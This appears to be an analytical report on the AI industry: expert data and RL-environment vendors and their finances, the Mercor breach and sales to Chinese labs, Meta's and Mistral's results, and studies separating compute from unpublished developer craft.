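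Marking with a rubric can produce wrong scores, as with any other verifier. Mercor says that AI marking agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on APEX, its test of professional work. If that rate applied to each criterion separately and the errors were independent, the AI and the reviewers would agree on every criterion in a ten-criterion rubric only 31% of the time.

Experts' time is not very expensive by the standards of AI development. If writing and reviewing a task takes ten hours at $75 an hour, and the expert's pay makes up two-thirds of the vendor's price, the developer pays about $1,125 per task. Two thousand such tasks would cost about $2.3 million, slightly more than IBM's estimate for the final pretraining run of Granite 3 8B.

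The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that the main bottleneck is keeping quality high as production grows, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google, warned vendors that broken environments make models worse.

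### How much money is involved

Mercor's finances are the best known, mainly because The Information, an American technology news site, obtained a financial document. 茄子 (2026) relays the document's main figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from developers of general-purpose models, and about two-thirds went to contractors. This implies that Mercor paid contractors nearly $16 million a week, which fits with its statement in May that it paid more than $14 million a week. In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

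There are also two estimates of buyers' spending. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025), policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an estimate that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year. Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian-language account of the magazine's own investigation, gives an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. Both estimates cover training data in general, so they don't show how much developers spend on RL environments.

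| Company | Figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in revenue | First half of 2026 | Financial document obtained by The Information, via 茄子 |
| Mercor | $20 billion valuation | November 2026 | Company announcement, via PYMNTS |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in revenue | 2024 | Press reports, via *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | Valuation of at least $25 billion | 2026 | Estimate in Forbes |
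| Scale AI | $870 million in revenue | 2024 | Press reports, via *Feeding the machine* |
| Scale AI | $14 billion from Meta for a 49% stake | 2025 | Press reports, via Hovde |
| AfterQuery | $100 million in annual recurring revenue | 2026 | Press reports, via ChinaTalk |

Reports of a vendor's revenue can differ widely. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts Mercor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $500 million in September 2025, while Forbes' Croatian-language article *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* says it had passed $1 billion by then. Revenue also overstates what the vendor itself adds, since Mercor pays most of its revenue to the experts. Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

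### Does the data make models better?

Developers' own reports say little about what they buy from expert data vendors. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) points out that large technology companies usually don't name the firms that supply their data work. Even Microsoft's long report doesn't give a full list of suppliers. 茄子 lists Thinking Machines Lab among Mercor's customers, but the only dataset the lab named in its legal filing on Inkling was Common Crawl. The people who do the work may not know much more, because some Mercor projects have code names and the contractors never officially learn who the client is.

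According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor published the results of training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,928 expert-written tasks. The model solved 16.11% of a separate set of 480 problems at the first attempt before training and 27.29% after. That gain is too large to be explained by chance. But Mercor has an interest in the result because it sells the tasks. It also compared the model only before and after training, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the experts. A better test would train a second copy of the model for just as long on tasks written by a model.

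There is little public evidence that purchased data improves models. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but this is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result. ChinaTalk argues that successive releases such as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share the same pretrained model, so any improvement must come from later training. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from purchased data rather than the developer's own data and methods.

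American developers may pay up to four or five times as much for a product if the vendor promises not to sell it to anyone else, according to ChinaTalk. This premium is some indirect evidence that the material has value, though developers may be overestimating that value. But Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that customers have cut their spending from time to time, and concludes that vendors are important but not absolutely crucial.

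### Suppliers that serve rivals

Expert data looks easier to control than data in general. Sastry and colleagues scored data low on concentration of supply, but four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for expert data, according to one industry count cited in Lawfare. The Lawfare article argues that these vendors have built up know-how over years of feedback from developers, and that switching to a vendor without that know-how is too costly for a developer.

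The history of the market suggests that switching is easier than this. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment business and supplied more than a thousand engineers to Scale before it began selling directly to developers. After Meta bought its stake in Scale in 2025, some of Scale's other customers doubted its neutrality and looked for alternatives. A few companies may dominate at any one time, but the leaders can change within a couple of years. ChinaTalk also describes dozens of smaller vendors, with new ones appearing all the time.

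Vendors have good reasons to sell the same product to many developers. Once a vendor has built an environment, another sale costs almost nothing, and the environment loses value as models improve. Off-the-shelf datasets are therefore especially profitable. An exclusive contract only partly protects the developer that pays for it, because the vendor's staff still remember which rubric rewarded the wrong behaviour and which tasks were too easy. The developer's tacit knowledge can therefore reach a competitor without anyone copying a file. Surge's website advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

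Vendors also learn about their customers' plans. Hovde explains that vendors often work alongside a developer's researchers during training, so they can see which abilities the developer is trying to improve. A vendor with several large customers therefore knows part of several unpublished recipes.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had stolen a maintainer's login details and used them to publish two versions of the library with hidden malicious code. These versions were online for about 40 minutes, and the code was designed to collect passwords and access keys from any machine that ran it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for sale.

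Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and 茄子 reports that the pause was still in force in July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The Next Web reports that the main worry was the possible exposure of how developers select data, what instructions they give experts and what they are training their models to do.

It is unclear whether the stolen files would help a competitor. Court filings and the hackers' claims describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Together these make up about all of the four terabytes, and none is obviously a customer's training data. But rubrics and instructions are text, so thousands of them would take up very little space, and the source code could show how Mercor organises its projects.

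Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* acknowledges this uncertainty but treats the theft as a serious warning. It reports an alleged asking price of $1 million, without exclusive rights, when Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The files would have been a bargain if they included a good share of Mercor's projects. But the low price could mean that the sellers had mostly personal records or expected buyers to doubt what was in the files.

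Hacking may not be necessary. Five former employees told Forbes that people at Mercor had suspected since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working there under stolen identities. Some allegedly worked on projects for American developers such as Anthropic, and Mercor considered them among its best programmers. A company that has to recruit tens of thousands of experts quickly will find it hard to check all their identities.

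### Sales to Chinese developers

Chinese developers can also buy from the same vendors. ChinaTalk names nine American companies with ties to Chinese developers, though the evidence varies and some of the companies may not have sold RL environments. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis and Forbes have linked Surge to Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

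The $500 million estimate is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. EconoTimes traces it to two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in revenue from Chinese customers. Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, or around $40 million a year at the company's annualised rate of $2 billion. If the estimate is right, more than $400 million must go to other vendors.

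Taken at face value, the estimate comes to about $83 million for each Chinese developer, or a twelfth of what Hovde reports for a leading developer. The gap in what they can buy may be much smaller, because off-the-shelf products can cost a quarter or a fifth as much as exclusive ones. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which saves them from paying for faulty environments. It also saves computing power, because every attempt a model makes in a broken environment is wasted. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating the model's attempts took more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning.

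In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia the following year and was seeking Chinese developers as clients. In December, the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale, publicly criticised Mercor over its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients, but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy American models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

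American export rules don't seem to cover most of these sales. Hovde wrote in September 2025 that much of the activity was outside the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. She thought some datasets might contain technology that was already controlled, and that the rules might cover some of the software vendors sell with their data. Forbes likewise found no serious regulatory barrier in 2026. An environment for cyberattacks or biology would be the most likely to fall under existing rules, but ChinaTalk did not establish that any vendor had sold one to a Chinese developer.

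Government contracts may give Washington more immediate influence. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and it reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes the listing. The advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy has called for limits on such sales and closer scrutiny of contractors that make them, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Congressman Michael McCaul has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts. His warning could well persuade Surge or Mercor, but a company that earns half its revenue from Chinese customers has less reason to comply.

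China also has its own suppliers. *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025) finds that Chinese companies keep much of their data work in-house or send it to labelling centres in smaller cities, which local governments often help to run. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that restrictions would only push China further towards self-reliance. But it describes Chinese firms as strong in cheap, basic labelling and credits some American companies with high-end expert work. A ban would probably raise costs and cause delays for Chinese developers at first. China has plenty of lawyers and programmers, so how long the disruption lasted would depend on how quickly domestic firms learned to manage experts and check their work.

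### Can developers do without the experts?

Models already do part of this work. They mark answers against rubrics, and Mercor uses a model to interview applicants. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much running AI models as it does on employees' salaries. ChinaTalk expects purchased environments will eventually be hardly worth their price, because a developer could ask a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra to build something similar.

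This route favours developers who are behind. A company with a weaker model can use a stronger one to write its tasks and rubrics, or train directly on the stronger model's answers. The leading developer has no stronger model to use. If its model misses the clause on unlimited liability, a rubric it writes may well omit the clause too, and training would then reward answers that leave it out. Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for abilities that no model yet has.

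Environments reduce the need for human judgement where a program can check the result. Mercor seems to be preparing for this, since in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. But someone still has to decide what counts as success, and for a contract analysis that requires a rubric written by an expert.

Conversations with users are another source, and vendors can't easily supply them to rivals. They show what people ask for and where a model frustrates them. But a user who asks for legal advice usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so these conversations are more useful for finding the tasks a developer needs than for getting the answers. A new developer also has few users to learn from.

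## Do well-funded developers still fall short with public methods available?

Meta had far more money than most of its rivals when it released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It had budgeted up to $72 billion for capital spending that year, much of it for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*. Its engineers had already trained Llama 3, and DeepSeek had published its account of R1 three months earlier. Yet the Llama 4 models disappointed, and Meta has not released Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

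Other developers have come close to the leaders after starting late or with much less computing power, so Meta's failure doesn't settle how much the unpublished part of a recipe matters.

### Meta before and after 2025

Meta planned to launch Behemoth in April 2025, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially. Capital Brief, citing the same report, adds that training problems had held Behemoth back and that staff doubted whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. The Journal did not name its sources, and the technical cause remains unclear.

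Meta's leaders were reportedly frustrated with the team behind Llama 4 and considered replacing its managers. Their frustration is weak evidence about why Llama 4 fell short, because a bad decision from above can also make a good team fail. Critics also accused Meta of manipulating the released models' test results, and a Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test questions (Fortune, 2026).

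In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Fortune (2026) describes a sweeping reorganisation that put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also began a costly campaign to recruit researchers from rivals.

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, but the tests may have changed in between, and Maverick did not reason at length before answering.

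Artificial Analysis revises the index often enough to make comparisons across versions misleading. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 60 in September 2026 and 45 on the version in use in October. The scores below are therefore comparable down each column but not across:

| Developer | July 2026 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 |
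| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3: about 57 | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 54 | Grok 4.6: 61 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Muse Spark 1.3: 61 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 51 | GLM-5.3: 60 |

Meta was nine points behind the leader in July and five in September. A version of Muse Spark 1.3 that reasons longer, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), except for Kimi K3's. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed that model within three points of Claude Fable 5. The September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

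Meta needed about ten months after the reorganisation to release a competitive model, and about fifteen to come within five points of the leader. It had plenty of chips before and after, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the failure. But the people, the management and the design of the models all changed together. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta presented Muse Spark as proof that a redesigned architecture worked and could support larger models. Other developers had also published another year of research by then. Meta's recovery is good evidence that a rich company can recover by spending heavily, but it doesn't show which of the purchases mattered.

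### Mistral's smaller budget

The founders of Mistral, a French company started in 2023, came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on the first Llama model. In early October 2026, Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights. By then it could also draw on detailed public recipes from DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Allen Institute and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company put the weights online on 29 October, after another three weeks of training had improved the model's coding and security scores.

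The preview scored 38 on the October version of the index, the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese open-weight models with scores between 39 and 46. The best closed models were much further ahead. On version 5 of the index, Raschka (2026) recorded 26 for Mistral Large 4 in early November, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model at 57. The two scores may come from different minor revisions of the index, but that would hardly explain a 31-point gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made such a revision in August, most scores moved by less than a point.

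Computing power probably accounts for part of this. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on about 3,000 GPUs, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft used about 8,000 newer ones for MAI-Thinking-1. Mistral also used newer chips for Large 4, but the number isn't known.

Compute is a less obvious explanation for the gap between Mistral and the Chinese developers. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with 18 billion active weights, while Mistral Large 4 has about 50 billion. A common estimate of training compute is

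C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. Z.ai could therefore have trained its smaller model on almost three times as much text for the same compute. Without the token counts, an outsider can't tell whether Z.ai had a better recipe or a longer run.

Mistral might also have had a different goal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is selling Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. These customers may accept a weaker model that they can run themselves. But Mistral also stresses coding and security, and its model doesn't clearly lead there. Large 4 solved 82% of one security test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, though both declined some of the tasks. On two other security tests, both models beat Large 4, scoring 63%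 and 58% to its 51% on one and 37% and 27% to its 16% on the other.

### Newcomers that came close

xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot also started in 2023. xAI's first researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established laboratories, so the company bought experience at the outset. It then built very large clusters, including one of 100,000 GPUs that the ByteDance engineers mentioned in 2025. By September 2026 its Grok 4.6 had drawn level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

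Mistral is a useful comparison for xAI because it began in the same year with similarly experienced founders. In September, GLM-5.3 was one point behind Grok 4.6, and on the October version of the index, GLM-5.3 was seven points ahead of Mistral Large 4. This indirect comparison puts xAI well ahead of Mistral. xAI's 100,000-GPU cluster was also over thirty times the size of the one Mistral used to train Large 3. If founders' experience had been enough, the two companies should have ended up closer together.

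DeepSeek built a strong model with much less compute than Meta. Khatri and colleagues' figure for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning implies that pretraining its base model took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 21 million (16,384 GPUs for 54 days), roughly eight times as many. In January 2025, by DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics test AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's GPU-hours cover one pretraining run and none of the experiments that led to it, so they understate the compute DeepSeek needed to develop its methods. Even so, the comparison makes a shortage of chips an unlikely explanation for Llama 4's shortcomings.

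Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 7.0 × 10²⁴ for MAI-Thinking-1. K2's successor, Kimi K3, was ahead of both xAI's and Meta's models in July 2026. But K3 has 104 billion active weights, more than three times as many as K2, so it may not have been cheap to train.

In cases like these, it can be unclear how much a newcomer depended on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Microsoft says it used no distillation from other companies' models for MAI-Thinking-1 and kept text written by language models out of its pretraining data. It reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software, and calls the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft ran these comparisons itself, and Sonnet 4.6 was not the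 leading model when the report appeared in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored higher on the index in April.

Microsoft showed that a company can build a strong model without training it on a rival model's answers, but it may not have relied on public methods alone. Its AI division grew out of a March 2024 deal to hire Mustafa Suleyman and much of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI. Microsoft also had contractual rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, under an agreement announced in October 2025. It isn't publicly known whether the team used any of those methods.

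### What a training organisation has to know

Some of the missing knowledge is about how to run a research team. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at several laboratories and on his own work at the Allen Institute.

A company does only a few large pretraining runs a year and has to decide which changes go into each one. Lambert thinks a company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. The changes in a run also have to work together. If a model combines ten changes, and each has a 10% chance of causing trouble alongside the others, the chance that none does is only about 35%. A company can therefore do a lot of good research and still fail to turn it into a good model.

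The people running the experiments usually know first what a model can do, so managers need to hear from them. Lambert describes several ways in which this goes wrong:

- A senior manager insists that work from their department go into the model before it can be released.
- Leaders impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support.
- Managers overreact to a failed run, although some runs are bound to fail.
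- The company tries to train too many models at once, or judges progress by a single test.

Unlike a data mixture, this advice is public, but a manager still has to recognise when a colleague is defending a bad idea because it is their own. Raffel's doubt about semi-isolated teams is similar, since somebody has to notice when a choice that suits one stage harms another.

Lambert judged, partly from the long gaps between Meta's releases, that the company was still looking for the right culture. This is an outsider's inference, but it is consistent with later reports of internal tension in The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. He also thinks Google took the longest of the successful laboratories to get its culture right, after reorganisations and confused launches such as its chatbot Bard. A late start or a lack of chips can't explain Google's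 slow progress, because its researchers had invented the transformer and it had enormous computing resources.

Lambert's own project gives some idea of how much effort a good public account can save. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 applied later training stages to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. More than twenty people worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024, using 100 to 600 GPUs at a time and evaluating about a thousand checkpoints. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the same methods now. He estimates that pushing the frontier costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work. But he calls compute "the largest determining factor of success", and advises companies with fewer than 500 high-end GPUs not to attempt a leading model with more than 7 billion weights.

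### Which explanation fits?

There are at least five explanations for why a well-funded developer might fall short, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Missing craft | A company with plenty of chips fails until it hires or trains people who have done the work before |
| Less compute | Developers rank roughly in order of the compute they use |
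| Poor organisation | Capable researchers fail together, then do better under different management |
| Late start | New companies trail older ones and catch up slowly |
| Different goals | The gap appears mainly in abilities the developer wasn't trying to build |

A late start is the weakest explanation. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot began in the same year and have had very different results, while Google and Meta had setbacks despite years of experience.

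Different goals can explain some of the remaining gaps. Meta says it wants strong models at very low cost, and Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per index task in September, against $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same score. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the leading American open-weight model in mid-October, but it scored only 26. NVIDIA makes the chips that most developers use, so it can hardly have been short of GPUs, but it may not have wanted to use them to compete with its customers. Different goals don't explain Behemoth's failure to improve, since the engineers were trying to improve it and could not.

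Compute predicts the gap between xAI and Mistral fairly well, but it would also have predicted success for Meta in 2025 and a much weaker model from DeepSeek. A developer seems to need a lot of compute to compete at all, but can still waste it.

Missing craft and poor organisation are much harder to tell apart. Meta had enough craft to train Llama 3 on over 16,000 GPUs, but Llama 4 was its first family of mixture-of-experts models, and engineers used to the older design would have met new problems with routing and stability. This suggests that Meta lacked craft. Google's history suggests poor organisation, because it already employed many of the field's best researchers when it was struggling. Meta's recovery is consistent with either explanation, since the company brought in new managers and new researchers within months of each other. A more informative case would be a company that replaced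 only its managers, or one that hired experienced engineers but kept its old structure.

The newcomers' experience suggests that a company with money and able researchers can acquire enough craft within about three years. Meta, with its existing staff and machines, took little more than a year. This doesn't show that craft is unnecessary, since xAI and Microsoft hired people who had it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot developed methods that others now copy.

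These are also only the cases that outsiders know about. A successful developer releases a model and often a report, while a failed project may end with its staff quietly reassigned. Suppose 20 companies try to build a leading model and five succeed. If every success becomes public but only one failure in ten does, outsiders will see five successes and one or two failures, and conclude that about three-quarters of attempts succeed, when only a quarter do. Behemoth became known as a failure only because Meta had announced it and insiders talked to a newspaper.

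Few companies also disclose how much compute they used. Cluster size is a poor substitute, because a company may use the same cluster to train many models or serve customers. If xAI needed ten times as much compute as Anthropic to reach a slightly lower score, that would be strong evidence that it lacked something unpublished. If it needed about the same amount, whatever it lacked can't have mattered much.

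## Does unpublished craft reduce to compute spent on experiments?

A developer that knows the right learning rate or data mixture usually learned it by testing alternatives. On one view, unpublished craft therefore consists of the results of past ablations (training runs that change one choice and hold the rest fixed), and a follower with enough compute can run them again. If so, secrecy mostly makes a follower spend more on compute, and a government that controls chips already controls most of what matters.

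The rival view is that judgement and assets are inputs separate from compute. Somebody has to decide which of many possible experiments to run, and no experiment produces a library of tasks written by lawyers. Microsoft AI gives two examples of choices that call for judgement. During pretraining, its team used dropout, randomly zeroing 15% of each layer's output. The team believes that such a high rate is not standard practice, but found that it helped. The team also let the learning rate fall only to a tenth of its peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because models trained this way did better after reinforcement learning. A follower could check either choice, but would first have to think of testing it, and a test of the second would have to continue through reinforcement learning.

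### Separating compute from craft in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each input contributes. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the compute used to train it:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β_0 + β log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

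Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds, which is 0 at a score of 50%. The constant β_0 sets the starting level. The other four terms divide up the differences between models:

- β log₁₀ C is the effect of training compute, C.
- δ_t is shared progress, meaning whatever improved all models released in the same period. The study uses three periods.
- ν_j is the developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce", compared with small developers.
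- ε is whatever is left over for the individual model.

Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so any other term that adds x to the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft's advantage over small developers was equivalent to 60.5 times as much, NVIDIA's to about 61 times and DeepSeek's to only 2.3 times. Models from the same company also differed widely. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

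These factors are large, but scores rise fairly slowly with compute. If a small developer's model scores 30%, its log-odds are −0.85. A 60.5-fold advantage adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 60.5, or about 1.41, which raises the log-odds to 0.56, a score of about 64%.

Compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models. The top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues break this gain into +2.9 from compute, +0.7 from shared progress, +0.3 from the developer and −1.3 from the individual model, since GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and conclude that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

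Craft mattered more in small models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that drop. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers explained about 14%, and nearly half was specific to individual models.

### Problems with the compute figures

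The study estimates compute from only the number of weights and training tokens, using the formula C ≈ 6ND. This leaves out reinforcement learning, experiments, and any larger "teacher" model that helped to train the one being scored. For example, the 50-fold reduction ends with Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The study's estimate of about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for Minitron corresponds to roughly 100 billion tokens, far too few to include the larger model's training. Part of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from compute that NVIDIA had already used to train the larger model.

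The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably much too high. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for large closed models, and used 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷, operations for this one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Running 100,000 chips constantly for 165 days at their full 16-bit speed would give 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, and 8-bit arithmetic could at most double that. At a more realistic third of full speed, Epoch's ranges imply between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶. If the true figure was 3 × 10²⁶, compute accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.5-point gain rather than 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when the researchers repeated the analysis without the outside estimates.

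The compute equivalent of a better method also depends on which models are used for the conversion. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, the shared progress measured in the same group (0.80 in log-odds) was equivalent to about 51 times as much compute, not 7.5 times. Overstated compute figures for the largest models could make compute look less effective than it is, so 51 may be too high. But the range from 7.5 to 51 shows how uncertain the conversion is for the models governments care about most.

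The developer effects are least certain for the leading closed developers. The central estimate of OpenAI's advantage over small developers is about 10 times, with a rough 95% range from 0.2 to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. The comparison could also understate the larger companies' advantages, because many small developers had fine-tuned a model that a larger company had pretrained, and so inherited that company's craft.

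Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would combine technique with data. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce to include high-quality datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning strategies and good engineering. A follower might rediscover a fine-tuning strategy by experiment, but not a dataset that another company commissioned from experts.

The study's data also end in March 2025. It leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Including them made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on scale. On a second test that covered difficult mathematics, compute explained 73% of the best model's performance, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Much of the craft described earlier, such as verifiers and RL environments, became important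 mainly after March 2025.

So the study gives good evidence that nobody reached the frontier without a great deal of compute. It can't show whether compute produces craft, because it doesn't count the compute that developers used to find their methods.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The available estimates suggest that most research compute doesn't go to final runs, the ones that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents shown to investors. The company reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption, since three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share for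 final runs only from 9.6% to 8%.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses the Olmo 3 project's own records.

| Developer | Period or project | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Basis |
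|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Press reports and estimates |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Company filing and estimates |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Company filing and estimates |
| Allen Institute | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Project records |

The dollar figures somewhat overstate how much computation experiments used, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Besides ablations, the rest of the money paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

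In Olmo 3, the share varied by stage. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining, 91–93% for reinforcement learning and 97.5% for mid-training and data mixing. In mid-training, that is 39 GPU-hours of development for each GPU-hour of the final run. Technical reports also describe mid-training poorly, as the NVIDIA researchers complained. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they ran each later stage many times to find good settings, because theory offers little guidance, especially for reinforcement learning.

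Denain and Wu infer that a competitor who learned what works could repeat the results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes video research. Three companies are too few to settle this, but Z.ai evidently still had to experiment a lot, despite the methods others had published.

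However, Z.ai's total spending was only about 4% of OpenAI's, and its GLM models later came close to the leaders. It can't have repeated all of OpenAI's experiments on that budget, though its spending has probably grown since. A follower can learn from papers and rumours, copy a rival's answers, or take encouragement from knowing that something is possible.

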